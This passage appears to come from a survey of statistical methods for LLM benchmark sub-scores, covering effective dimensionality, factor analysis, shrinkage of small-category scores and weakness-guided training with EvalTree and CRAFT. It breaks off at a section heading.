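The statistic based on rankings did show a difference. With a single ability, every domain should rank the models in roughly the same order. The median rank correlation between domains was 0.43, while the single-ability simulations averaged 0.68 and only 0.6% of them fell below 0.43. Abilities with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 would typically produce a figure like 0.43, but they should have been easy to detect using the domain labels. The models may instead differ in abilities that cut across the domains,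 such as careful calculation, which the simulations did not include.

The remaining statistic, which compared ability estimates from single domains with the overall estimate, was consistent with a single ability but had little power to detect separate ones. The results are good evidence against reading a lead in chemistry as a special talent for chemistry, but weaker evidence that models rank in the same order in every domain. They cover only about a fifth of the benchmark, all of it multiple choice, where a model can sometimes succeed by eliminating wrong options.

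### Labels and dimensions

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, looked at the same problem across 22 benchmarks and benchmark collections. They use a measure called effective dimensionality, which estimates how many independent ways of differing the models show on a benchmark. The calculation has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each item, a column for each model, and a 1 or 0 for each result.
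2. Subtract each item's average, so that differences in difficulty drop out.
3. Break the remaining variation into independent directions. Each direction is a pattern in which some models do better and others worse.
4. Calculate each direction's share of the variation, square the shares, add them up, and divide 1 by the sum.

If four directions each account for a quarter of the variation, the result is 1 / (4 × 0.25²) = 4. If one direction accounts for 81%, the result is about 1.5, no matter how many small directions share the rest.

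| Benchmark | Labels | Level of analysis | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 14 subjects | Subject | 1.1 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 20 categories | Item | 1.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 1 (practical coding) | Item | 29 |

The 81% in the example is the real figure for the Berkeley leaderboard. Sha and Zhao grouped its 20 categories by how similarly they ranked 109 models, and got seven groups. The categories for simple function calls in Python, Java and JavaScript were all in the same group.

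BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, has only one label but a far higher value, 29. That value is an overestimate because some directions look large by chance, even in a table of random ones and zeros. Sha and Zhao therefore shuffled the results and kept only the eight or nine directions that were larger than 95% of those in the shuffled tables. They then split the models into random halves 50 times and checked whether the same directions appeared in both halves. Only the first was clearly reproducible and the second marginally so, and they put the reliable total at two or three.

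Variety of topic did not explain the high effective dimensionality. A sample of 100 tasks that all used pandas, a software library for handling tables, had an effective dimensionality of about 18, while a sample spread over seven libraries had about 19. Observable similarities between tasks, including shared libraries, difficulty and solution length, explained only 10.6% of the variation in how strongly results on different tasks were correlated. Sha and Zhao think the rest comes from the logic of each task. Dividing BigCodeBench scores by library would therefore miss most of the ways models differ on it.

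### Why MMLU-Pro gives 6.8 by item and 1.1 by subject

MMLU-Pro results from 47 models have an effective dimensionality of 6.8 when analysed by item and 1.1 when analysed by subject. The difference arises mainly because a single right-or-wrong result is very noisy, and averaging the results within each subject removes that noise.

The largest direction holds 36% of the item-level variation. Suppose that the other 64% were pure noise, spread evenly over the 45 other directions that 47 models allow. The formula would then give

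1 / (0.364² + 45 × (0.636 / 45)²) = 7.1

The actual value of 6.8 is close to this, so a single ability plus noise could produce nearly all of it. A subject score averages about 875 items, which cuts the variance of independent noise by the same factor but keeps the differences between models that all the items share. After averaging, the subjects rank the models almost identically. The rank correlation between two subjects averages 0.95, and it is 0.99 between mathematics and physics.

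When Sha and Zhao simulated benchmarks with a known number of abilities, effective dimensionality ranked the benchmarks correctly but overestimated the number of abilities by a factor of 1.5 to 8. The measure also depends on which models are included. A different set of 118 models gave a higher value for MMLU-Pro, 20.8 when calculated by item. Sha and Zhao attribute the increase to the larger number of models, but a value of 20.8 is possible only if the largest direction accounts for at most 22% of the variation, so these models probably also differed less in overall ability.

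If economics, physics and chemistry all require calculation, their averages will depend on it to a similar degree, and comparing them can't show that calculation is a separate skill. The subject-level figure of 1.1 is good evidence that these models rank in nearly the same way under all 14 labels, but it doesn't show that MMLU-Pro measures only one ability.

Subject scores can still be useful when they are highly correlated. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a subject with 800 items has a reliability of about 0.99. With an average correlation of 0.95 between subjects, the total would predict about 95% of the variation in a typical subject's true scores. The sub-score would therefore narrowly pass Haberman's test, thanks to its large number of items. Someone who wants to know how often a model gets law questions right should use the law score, even though the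 models that do best at law mostly do best in the other subjects too.

### One factor, three or eight?

Factor analysis is another way to look for separate abilities. It treats models as test-takers and searches for a few underlying scores, called factors, that would explain why results on different tests rise and fall together. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the aim as separating this shared variation from the noise in each task.

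Several recent studies found one dominant factor in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations (models at particular settings, such as high reasoning effort) on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. In its three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation shared by the benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation across six creative domains and 83 models, and that factor remained after adjusting for reasoning ability.

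Researchers disagree more about how many smaller factors to count. *From Benchmarks to Skills* finds eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks, according to Zhu's summary. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier study of 29 models that identified three: language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variation, but up to three factors are larger than random data would produce.

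Part of the disagreement comes from how studies decide which factors to keep. One common rule keeps any factor that explains more variance than a single average test would. Another, parallel analysis, keeps only factors larger than the corresponding ones in random data. When few models are tested, random data can contain large factors, so parallel analysis may reject a real but small one. In Zhu's data, both rules kept one factor, and the benchmarks of professional work did not form a second.

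In another test, Zhu predicted each professional benchmark from the other eleven. The average score on those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the omitted benchmark, and three factors explained 81%. So the benchmarks contain some information that one number misses, even though no second factor was large enough to keep. The improvement was small. It appeared with linear methods, which fitted best, but the single average did better with methods based on decision trees.

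The clearest disagreement comes from safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight of them with 134 models. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted badly, while three explained 77%:

- Strictness of refusal. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also did so on SORRY-Bench, and they refused more harmless requests as well.
- Truthfulness, which had almost no correlation with strictness (0.01).
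- Contextual harm, which had a correlation of 0.65 with strictness.

It makes sense that safety behaviour has more dimensions than ability. More training tends to improve mathematics and law together, but developers choose how cautious a model should be, and more caution raises some safety scores and lowers others.

The factors did not follow the benchmarks' labels. Five of the eight benchmarks are supposed to measure refusal of harmful requests, but they fell into three groups. Do-Not-Answer, for example, was grouped with a test of truthfulness. The groups match how the benchmarks are marked. Language models marked all four benchmarks in the strictness group, simple text matching marked both in the contextual harm group, and smaller automatic scorers marked the two in the truthfulness group. Some of the separation between the factors may therefore come from the marking rather than the tested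 models' behaviour.

A bifactor model measures more directly what a category adds. In the version that *AI Cartography* (2026) describes, each item's result depends on a general factor and on a second factor that affects only items from the same benchmark. The two kinds of factor are assumed to be uncorrelated, so the analysis can divide each item's variation into a general part and a part specific to its benchmark. The paper notes that this assumption is unlikely to hold for real abilities.

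### What holds for many models may not hold for one

All these studies describe differences between models in a population, so they can't establish that two abilities are inseparable within a model. For example, children get better at both reading and running between the ages of five and fifteen, so the two would be strongly correlated in a school with pupils of all those ages. But a coach can improve a child's running without affecting their reading. Similarly, newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, which creates a general factor whether or not the abilities depend on each other.

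There is good evidence that age and size contribute to the general factor. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. When Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no fall at all. Zhu reports that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* made a similar adjustment for size, which lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. Substantial correlations remain after both adjustments, so age and size don't fully explain the general factor.

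The choice of models can reverse the correlation between two benchmarks. Sha and Zhao compared scores on MATH with scores on MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems. Across 4,576 models on a public leaderboard, the rank correlation was about 0.5. In a selection of 188 better-known models, it was −0.64. Differences in model size between the two groups explain much of this, but the correlation among the 188 models remained negative after they adjusted for size, so how those models were selected or trained probably matters too.

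Models at the top of the same leaderboard also differ in more ways than those just below them. Sha and Zhao sorted the models by average score and calculated the effective dimensionality of the six benchmarks for groups of 500 models. This figure fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that leading developers emphasise different skills in training, such as reasoning or following instructions. The model with the best average ranked only 441st on MATH, so the average would have been a poor guide for a buyer who needed a model for mathematics.

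Targeted training is the most obvious way for abilities to separate. If a developer trains a model heavily on code, its coding score may rise much more than its law score. There is a slight sign of this in BigCodeBench, where the second direction separates models specialised in code from general-purpose ones. Sinharay and colleagues cite unpublished data showing a similar pattern in people. Candidates' sub-scores on a psychology exam were more closely related to the number of courses they had taken in the relevant area than to the number they had taken in other areas. Removing material on one subject from the training data could also leave a model weak in that subject but otherwise strong.

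The best test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the material for one category, then measure both on all the categories. Sha and Zhao call for controlled training experiments to find out what causes the negative correlations they observed. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) instead looks for separate abilities inside individual models. It defines ten abilities, creates a set of diagnostic questions for each, and identifies the model parameters that matter most for those questions. It then disables these parameters to learn which abilities a benchmark depends on. The results were similar in three models. This evidence is more relevant to a single model than a correlation across many models, but the researchers chose the ten abilities in advance, so the method can't show that those ten are the right way to divide a model's skills.

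Haberman's test has the same limitation as the factor studies, because it predicts a sub-score from the total using the relationship between the two in a particular population. Suppose models with a total of 80% usually get about 75% in biology. A developer then filters biology out of the training data, and the new model still has a total of 80% but gets only 30 of 100 biology questions right. The 95% interval for its biology score is 22–40%, far below the 75% predicted from its total. The usual relationship doesn't apply to this model, so its biology answers are much better evidence of its ability in biology than its total is.

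## Can small-category scores be made more reliable?

A small category's own score is noisy, while the more precise total may be a poor guide to that category. Shrinkage combines the two by moving the sub-score toward a value predicted from related data, moving noisier sub-scores further. The idea is common in survey statistics, where a large survey may include only a few people from each district. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) traces the standard method to Fay and Herriot in 1979 and argues that AI evaluators now have the same problem, because they spread a limited number of tests over many domains.

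### A weighted average of two estimates

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, applied shrinkage to language models. Their estimate for a category is

w × own score + (1 − w) × predicted score

and the weight w is

between-category variance / (between-category variance + variance of own score)

The variance of a category's own score is its standard error squared, p(1 − p) / n. The between-category variance measures how far true sub-scores tend to be from their predictions.

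Suppose a model scores 40% in a category where the prediction is 65%. The between-category variance is 0.01, so true sub-scores typically differ from their predictions by about 10 points.

| Items | Variance of own score | Weight on own score | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.29 | 58% |
| 50 | 0.0048 | 0.68 | 48% |
| 200 | 0.0012 | 0.89 | 43% |

The estimate depends mostly on the prediction when a category has ten items, and mostly on the category's own score when it has 200. If the assumptions hold, the estimate from ten items has a typical error of 8.4 points, compared with 15.5 for the category's own score alone and 10 for the prediction alone.

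Evaluators don't know the between-category variance in advance, so they estimate it from the results, which is why statisticians call the method empirical Bayes. They average the squared gaps between each category's own score and its predicted score, then subtract the part that chance would produce. If the squared gaps average 0.034 and chance accounts for 0.024, the estimated between-category variance is 0.01. If chance accounts for the whole average, the estimate is zero and every category gets its predicted score. In the earlier example of 20 categories with the same true sub-score of 70%, the lowest score was about 53% by chance alone. Shrinkage would move it back to about 70%, so that category would no longer look like a weakness.

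The formula doesn't adjust perfect scores, even when they are partly luck. Their estimated variance is zero, as with the normal interval, so w is 1 and the estimate stays at 100%.

Fogliato and colleagues made the predictions with a method based on decision trees. Its inputs were the text of the questions, the model's confidence in its answers, and which model and task each score came from. The model's identity and confidence helped most, and the text added little. The predictions for any one model were therefore similar across categories, so the method mainly pulled each sub-score toward that model's general level.

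### How much shrinkage helped

Fogliato and colleagues tested the method on 12 multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU. They treated the score on all of a category's items as its true sub-score. They then drew smaller samples from each dataset 1,000 times and compared the estimates with the true sub-scores.

On average, the mean squared error was 30% lower than for the plain category score and 20% lower than for the regression's predictions alone. Getting the same 30% reduction by adding items would take about 43% more of them in every category. The 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than ordinary ones, though on some datasets they contained the true score slightly less than 95% of the time.

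In another experiment, every category had the same number of items. The table shows the median change in mean squared error compared with the plain score.

| Items per category | Prediction alone | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% lower | 19% lower |
| 20 | 3% higher | 16% lower |
| 50 | 52% higher | 14% lower |

Shrinkage doesn't always help. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, the plain score had a typical error of about 3 points, the combined estimate 4, and the prediction alone 14. Most of these categories were large, so their own scores were already precise, and adding poor predictions made them less accurate. On two other text-generation datasets, the combined estimate cut the mean squared error by about a fifth (TriviaQA) and by more than half (SQuAD 2.0).

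The method also needs enough categories to estimate the between-category variance. On two tabular datasets with fewer than ten groups, the prediction alone did better than the combination. An evaluator with only five categories could include results from several models, as Fogliato and colleagues did, so that each model-category pair counts as a group.

The four language models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, such as Gemma-2b and Mistral-7B. The formula works the same way for larger models, but the gain depends on how much a model's sub-scores differ, so it may not be 30% for current systems.

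### Hierarchical models

Work on newer systems mostly uses hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate success rates at every level of a benchmark at once. These models assume that the rates for a domain's subdomains vary around a common value, and that the rates for domains vary around an overall value. The estimate for a subdomain with few items therefore also uses data from related subdomains, which statisticians call partial pooling.

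The UK's AI Security Institute has released software for this. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. The software's 95% intervals were 44–49% and 83–85%. Ordinary 95% intervals would be almost identical, because with this many items there is little need to borrow information from other categories. The paper compares its 95% intervals with conventional ones that extend only one standard error either side, which makes the conventional method look more overconfident than it is. It also recommends the software for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but doesn't test it against known true scores.

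A more useful demonstration covers o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten runs per task. On most tasks, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. A statistical model that gave each task its own chance of success fitted the data much better than one that didn't. Without separate chances for each task, evaluators would be counting repeated runs as extra tasks.

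Luettgau and colleagues' rule for judging two models equal is unsafe for small categories. They conclude that the models perform equally if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. But a model that answers eight of ten questions correctly has an interval of 49–94%, which contains the 67–73% interval of a model that answers 700 of 1,000 correctly. The first model could still be 20 points better or worse than the second.

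In February 2026, NIST published results from a related method for 22 leading models on three benchmarks. On real and simulated data, the method gave scores similar to simple averages but with narrower intervals, provided its assumptions fitted the data. It also estimates each question's difficulty. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for these models than physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. A prediction of a model's chemistry score should therefore allow for question difficulty rather than copy the model's average in other subjects.

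Other studies differ in what they pool:

- *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) lets subdomains borrow only within their own domain. Algebra could borrow from geometry, for example, but not from law.
- *DEPART* (2026) compares models across languages, where many combinations of a language and a benchmark have only one trial. It separates a language's general effect from its effect on a particular model or benchmark.
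- *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compares people who had an AI model with people who had only the internet, on five tasks. The researchers fitted versions with and without pooling across tasks and used cross-validation, which checks predictions on omitted data, to choose between them. They chose a pooled version.
- *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) addresses tasks with few human labels. It supplements them with an AI model's predictions and learns from other tasks how to correct those predictions, because the labels within one task were too few.

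### Borrowing from other subjects and overlapping groups

Educational testers can borrow from the same candidate's results in other subjects. Sinharay and colleagues apply this to Mary, the invented candidate from the previous section, who got 12 out of 30 in mathematics. Her mathematics score alone gave an estimate of 13.1, and her total gave 18.3. A weighted average uses both:

19.4 + 0.62 × (12 − 19.4) + 0.11 × (75 − 78.6) = 14.4

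Across all candidates, such averages removed 79% to 87% of the squared error, depending on the subject. They did better than both the sub-score and the total in all four subjects, including the three whose plain sub-scores had failed Haberman's test. An augmented sub-score, a more general version that gives each of the other subjects its own weight, performs about the same.

Like Haberman's test, these methods assume that the usual relationship between subjects holds for the person or model being scored. They are also hard to explain to candidates, who may object that their writing affects their reading score. Sinharay and colleagues suggest comparing the methods to car insurance, where premiums depend on more than a driver's own record.

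Some benchmarks have overlapping groups, such as items labelled by both language and subject, and combining labels quickly produces small groups. The medical dataset in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) has 5,000 patients, including 620 women over 80 but only six Hispanic women over 80. The paper uses structured regression, which estimates an effect for each attribute and an extra effect for each combination, with a penalty that removes effects the data don't clearly support. The estimate for the six women then comes mostly from data on other women, other patients over 80 and other Hispanic patients. This assumes that the effects mostly add up and that few combinations are exceptional. On multiple-choice benchmarks, Fogliato and colleagues found structured regression about as accurate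 as their own method.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar structure but can also use results from other organisations that have tested the same AI system. A hospital could improve its estimates with results from other hospitals, which would need to share only their group averages and counts, not patients' data. Data from even one other organisation improved accuracy.

SureMap sets how much to borrow with a formula that estimates the error from the observed scores alone. It assumes that the group averages follow normal distributions and that individual results vary equally in every group. The second assumption is wrong when one group scores 95% and another 50%, but it avoids the flaw with perfect scores, because a group of ten gets the same variance whatever its score.

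In simple cases, SureMap reduces every effect by a percentage, while the penalty in structured regression subtracts an amount that doesn't grow with the effect. Structured regression therefore preserves more of a very large gap in one group.

### Isolated failures

Shrinkage lowers the average error across categories, but it can make the estimate for an unusual category much worse. For example, a safety benchmark might have 20 types of harmful request, with ten items each. If a model's true refusal rate is 90% for 19 types but only 40% for requests to help stalk someone, the average is 87.5% and the between-category variance is about 0.012. If the model refuses four of the ten stalking requests, shrinkage gives that observed 40% a weight of only 0.33 and raises the estimate to 72%, so a developer that requires a refusal rate of 70% would pass the model.

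If the overall rate and the between-category variance are known, shrinkage cuts the typical error for the other 19 types from 9.5 to 5.5 points but raises the error for stalking from 15 to 32. The mean squared error over all 20 types still falls by 17%, so the average hides the larger error for stalking. This is a bad tradeoff for a safety evaluator, because a missed failure can harm people, while a false alarm leads to some extra testing.

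*Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) reviews shrinkage in economics and explains when the trade is worthwhile. Researchers there use shrinkage for decisions about many units at once, such as which of a district's schools to reform. It understates how good or bad the true outliers are but improves the decisions overall. Hull and Kolesár say researchers don't need it to estimate the effect of one particular teacher. Fogliato and colleagues also warn against using their own method if only some categories matter, because its intervals reach 95% coverage only on average over all categories. Coverage for an unusual category can be much lower.

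Shrinkage can also mislead when small categories tend to be harder. In the invented benchmark from the first section, Model A did worst on laboratory safety, which was also the smallest category. Pulling that score toward the total of 74% would make the model look safer only because the benchmark's makers wrote few laboratory questions.

The easiest safeguard is to publish the category's raw result alongside the estimate. Four refusals out of ten have a Wilson interval of 17–69%, so a reader who sees both can tell that an estimate of 72% conflicts with the category's own results.

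Evaluators can also build this check into the method. Sinharay and colleagues describe an index from 1987 that combines the observed and predicted scores only if they don't differ significantly, and otherwise keeps the observed score. If the true refusal rate were 87.5%, the chance of four or fewer refusals out of ten would be about 1 in 2,000, so this rule would keep the 40%. The rule helps less with milder failures. If a category's true rate were 70%, its observed score on ten items usually wouldn't differ significantly from the predicted score, so the index would still raise it.

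Another solution is to allow for outliers. Suppose an evaluator assumes that 95% of categories have a refusal rate of 90%, while the other 5% could have any rate from 0 to 100%. A category with four refusals out of ten is then almost certainly an outlier, and its estimated rate is 43%. Eight out of ten would still give an estimate of 90%. The evaluator has to guess how common outliers are, but the guess matters little here, since assuming 1% instead of 5% only raises the estimate for four out of ten to 48%. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) makes a related proposal for educational tests. It criticizes the usual methods for using a single variance to control the pooling for every group, and lets the amount of pooling adapt instead.

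Evaluators can best make a small category's score more reliable by adding test items, when they can get them. If the model refused 40 out of 100 stalking requests, even the original formula would give 48%, well below the developer's limit. For a pass-or-fail decision about a single hazard, evaluators should rely on that hazard's own results and use shrinkage mainly to summarise many categories.

### Merging categories, adding items, or reporting no score

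A simpler remedy, which is often enough, is to merge similar categories. Sinharay and colleagues, for example, suggest combining "Physics: theory" and "Physics: applications" into one physics score. The merged score is more reliable but less specific. Like shrinkage, merging can hide a real difference between categories, because both get the same score. If a model gets 90% on 40 items in one category and 40% on ten items in another, the merged score is 80%. Herlihy and colleagues criticise the habit of putting small groups into an "other" category because it can hide harm to one of them. Evaluators should therefore choose which categories to merge based on similar content, before they see the results.

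Benchmark developers who can write more items should add them to the categories where they could change a decision. Suppose a company requires 80% in every category. If the model scores 60% in a category, about 23 items are enough for a normal-approximation 95% interval to exclude 80%. If it scores 75%, about 290 are needed. Adding the same number of items to every category would waste many of them on categories where the result is already clear.

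The last option is to report no sub-score. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. A fixed minimum like this prevents many weak claims, but in the stalking example it would also remove the only sign of a serious failure. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the count, four refusals out of ten, without a percentage or ranking.

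## How do fine-grained results guide training?

A developer who knows which kinds of item a model fails can train it on more material of those kinds. *AutoDataBench* (2026) is a test of whether AI agents can do this work. *AutoDataBench* (2026) describes how data teams do it: they run the model on a benchmark, read the transcripts, write new tasks aimed at the places where it broke down, and check each task's difficulty and quality. With retraining and a final test added, the loop has six steps:

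1. Record the model's outcome on every item.
2. Group the items, for example by the skill they need.
3. Find the groups where the model does badly.
4. Collect or generate training examples for those groups.
5. Train the model further on the examples.
6. Test the new model on items that played no part in the diagnosis.

How a developer groups the results determines what they will teach the model. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) lists several ways to group them, including by type of error, the tool involved, the length of the task and the stage at which the model failed. Two coding agents may both solve 40% of a set of long tasks but need different training examples, because one loses track of its own changes and the other lacks knowledge of a software library.

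Some items require several skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) handles these with a method from educational testing that infers a model's ability in each skill from its pattern of right and wrong answers. If a model solves problems with fractions but fails those that combine fractions with geometry, geometry is more likely to be the weakness.

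Category averages show where a model does poorly but not what goes wrong. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026), a paper on image-editing models, picks categories where a model scores low in absolute terms or trails a reference model. An AI agent then compares the model's failures and successes in each category. When a model failed at replacing backgrounds, for example, the agent asked for training pictures that show the product clearly, paired with explicit instructions about what to preserve.

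### EvalTree: grouping items by skill

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVALTREE*, automate the grouping and the search for weak groups. The result is a weakness profile, a list in plain words of the kinds of item on which a model does badly. The method first arranges a benchmark's items into a tree:

1. A language model reads each question with its solution and describes the skill it needs in a short phrase.
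2. Another model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the items into between two and ten groups with similar phrases. It then divides each group again, usually until only single items remain.
4. A language model names each group by summarising the names of the smaller groups inside it.

Each group is a node of the tree, and a model gets a score at every node. On MATH, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on a node for counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% on one for geometry with trigonometry.

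The user sets a threshold, such as 40%, and a node counts as weak only if the model's score is significantly below it. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, that means at most 3 correct answers out of 20, or at most 31 out of 100. A node with five items can't count as weak at this threshold, even if the model gets every item wrong.

The model must also score significantly below the threshold on every group of at least 20 items directly under the node. If a model does badly on algebra overall but well on basic arithmetic within it, "algebra" would be too broad a diagnosis, so the search continues further down the tree for the weak part.

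This involves many statistical tests, and Zeng and colleagues don't correct for multiple comparisons, so some nodes in a profile may be there by chance. They leave users to allow for this when choosing the threshold. To check the profiles, they sorted unused test items into the tree. Models generally scored below the threshold on the items sorted into weak nodes, so the profiles were mostly right.

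They also simulated a model with ten planted weaknesses on MATH. It had a 70% chance of solving an ordinary item and a 14% chance if the item involved one of the weaknesses. On average, 71% of the items under each weakness that EvalTree named involved a planted weakness, compared with 48% for TextDiff and 35% for QualEval, two earlier methods. The earlier methods missed fewer of the affected items, but only because they named broad areas such as "properties of polynomials".

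### What EvalTree's diagnosis added to training

For the training experiments, a language model wrote 128 new problems aimed at the weak nodes, using five existing items from the relevant node as examples each time, and then wrote the solutions. Zeng and colleagues trained one model for mathematics and another for DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems.

| | MATH | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
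| Model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B |
| Items used for diagnosis | 4,000 | 600 |
| Separate test items | 1,000 | 400 |
| Weak nodes | 9 | 5 |
| Accuracy before training | 48.7% | 29.2% |
| Accuracy after training | 52.4% ± 0.3 | 36.9% ± 0.3 |

EvalTree compared training data guided by its own diagnosis with the same amount of data guided by TextDiff, by QualEval, or by a general description of the whole benchmark. EvalTree's data gave the highest accuracy on both tests. On MATH, it raised accuracy by 3.7 points, 2.5 times the gain from the general description, which was therefore about 1.5 points. So the diagnosis accounts for roughly 2.2 of the 3.7 points, and any similar mathematics data would have produced the rest.

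The ± figures are standard errors over five training runs, and they don't include the variation from which items were in the test. A score of 52% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.6 points from that source alone. Even in a paired comparison, the uncertainty in the 2.2-point advantage is larger than ± 0.3.

The gain also depends on how the tree is built. With a different clustering algorithm, accuracy on MATH was about the same (52.9%), but accuracy on DS-1000 was only 33.4%, a gain little more than half the original.

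Zeng and colleagues also tested the diagnosis on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They took 10,000 of its requests and recorded how often an AI judge preferred Llama 3.2 3B's answer to Gemma 2 2B's. EvalTree found groups of requests where Llama's win rate was lower than in the groups found by other methods. They didn't run a training experiment on WildChat, so the evidence that the method improves models is limited to mathematics and programming.

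### A weak score caused by the voters

Low scores at a node can also come from the way answers are judged. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. When Zeng and colleagues ranked 64 models at each node of the benchmark's tree, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 did surprisingly badly on ethical and sensitive communication, well behind small models such as Alpaca 13B.

An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the requests at this node as toxic, compared with 4.7% in the whole dataset. The better-known models often refused such requests, and voters preferred the models that complied. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters chose it 51% of the time overall and 87% at this node.

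The 87% may rest on as few as 38 comparisons, since the paper's exact figures, 86.84% and 97.37% (with ties included), match 33 and 37 out of 38. The total could also be a multiple of 38. Even with only 38 comparisons, the Wilson interval is 73–94%, far above the overall 51%. A developer who treated the low ranking as a weakness and trained the model to improve it would have taught the model to comply with toxic requests.

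Wrong answer keys can mislead a developer in the same way, so it is worth checking the failed items before generating any data. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) flagged 8% of MATH items and 56% of GPQA items for review because stronger models in the Qwen3 series did worse than expected on them.

### CRAFT: grouping rubric criteria

EvalTree assigns each question to one skill, although a long answer can succeed in some ways and fail in others. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups pairs of a prompt and a rubric criterion by skill. If a legal answer cites the right statute but misses an exception, the criterion about the statute counts towards one skill and the criterion about the exception towards another.

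The study used PRBench, a set of professional questions with expert rubrics. The finance part has 629 prompts and 10,806 criteria, and the legal part has 532 prompts and 9,637 criteria. A language model described the skill behind each criterion, and clustering and further language-model calls arranged the descriptions into a tree. Another model judged whether each answer met each criterion, and these judgments gave each node a pass rate.

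CRAFT then picks non-overlapping nodes with the lowest pass rates, at any level of the tree, from those with more than 30 criteria. This minimum gives only limited protection against noisy pass rates. Each prompt has about 18 criteria, so 30 could come from only a few prompts, and criteria for the same answer aren't independent.

For each weak node, a language model wrote 40 prompts and a teacher model answered them. Gupta and colleagues aimed for 1,000 training examples per model and compared the results with two alternatives that used the same teacher, amount of data and training settings. One used EvalTree to choose the weak areas, and the other, Random, started from prompts drawn at random from the same domain.

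### Why the random baseline matters

Suppose a model's finance score rises by five points after training on 1,000 examples from its weak areas. Diagnosing those areas may have helped, but any 1,000 finance examples could have taught the model some vocabulary and a better way to set out an answer. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one can't separate these effects. The Random baseline uses the same amount of finance data without the diagnosis, so a higher score than Random is evidence that the diagnosis helped. A higher score than EvalTree only shows that one diagnosis works better than another.

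The final test covered seven legal and six finance benchmarks, none of which had been used for the diagnosis. The table gives the average accuracy in each domain.

| Domain and model | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, Qwen3-4B | 49.9 ± 2.5 | 51.7 ± 1.4 | 53.0 ± 0.8 |
| Legal, Qwen3-8B | 61.2 ± 0.8 | 62.1 ± 0.4 | 61.5 ± 0.5 |
| Legal, Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 ± 0.2 | 50.7 ± 0.2 | 51.7 ± 0.2 |
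| Legal, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 ± 0.7 | 48.2 ± 0.8 | 51.0 ± 0.8 |
| Finance, Qwen3-4B | 37.6 ± 0.3 | 40.8 ± 1.1 | 46.0 ± 1.4 |
| Finance, Qwen3-8B | 44.1 ± 1.1 | 43.5 ± 0.2 | 45.1 ± 1.9 |
| Finance, Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 ± 0.5 | 38.6 ± 0.0 | 39.8 ± 1.4 |
| Finance, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 ± 0.2 | 36.0 ± 0.0 | 42.5 ± 0.8 |

CRAFT beat Random in all eight rows, by an average of 3.1 points. EvalTree beat Random in only five, and its average lead across all eight was 0.7 points. A diagnosis can therefore be no better than choosing at random, even when the method behind it did well in its original tests.

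CRAFT's lead is between 3.1 and 8.4 points for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, but at most 1.4 points for the other two models. The ± figures are standard deviations over repeated test runs of the same trained model, so they don't show how much the result would change if the model were retrained. In a separate experiment in the same paper, CRAFT's averages for the same models and domains differed from those in the table by up to 2.6 points, so the small leads could easily be due to chance.

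Gupta and colleagues don't report scores for the untrained models. Random is the right comparison for judging the diagnosis, but a developer also needs to know whether the training was worth doing. All three datasets may have made some models worse, with CRAFT's doing the least harm.

CRAFT and Random also differ in more than the diagnosis. CRAFT's prompt writer was given a description of each skill and its neighbours in the tree, which may have made the data clearer or more varied. A stricter control would use the same tree but choose its nodes at random.

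### When a higher score is not a better model

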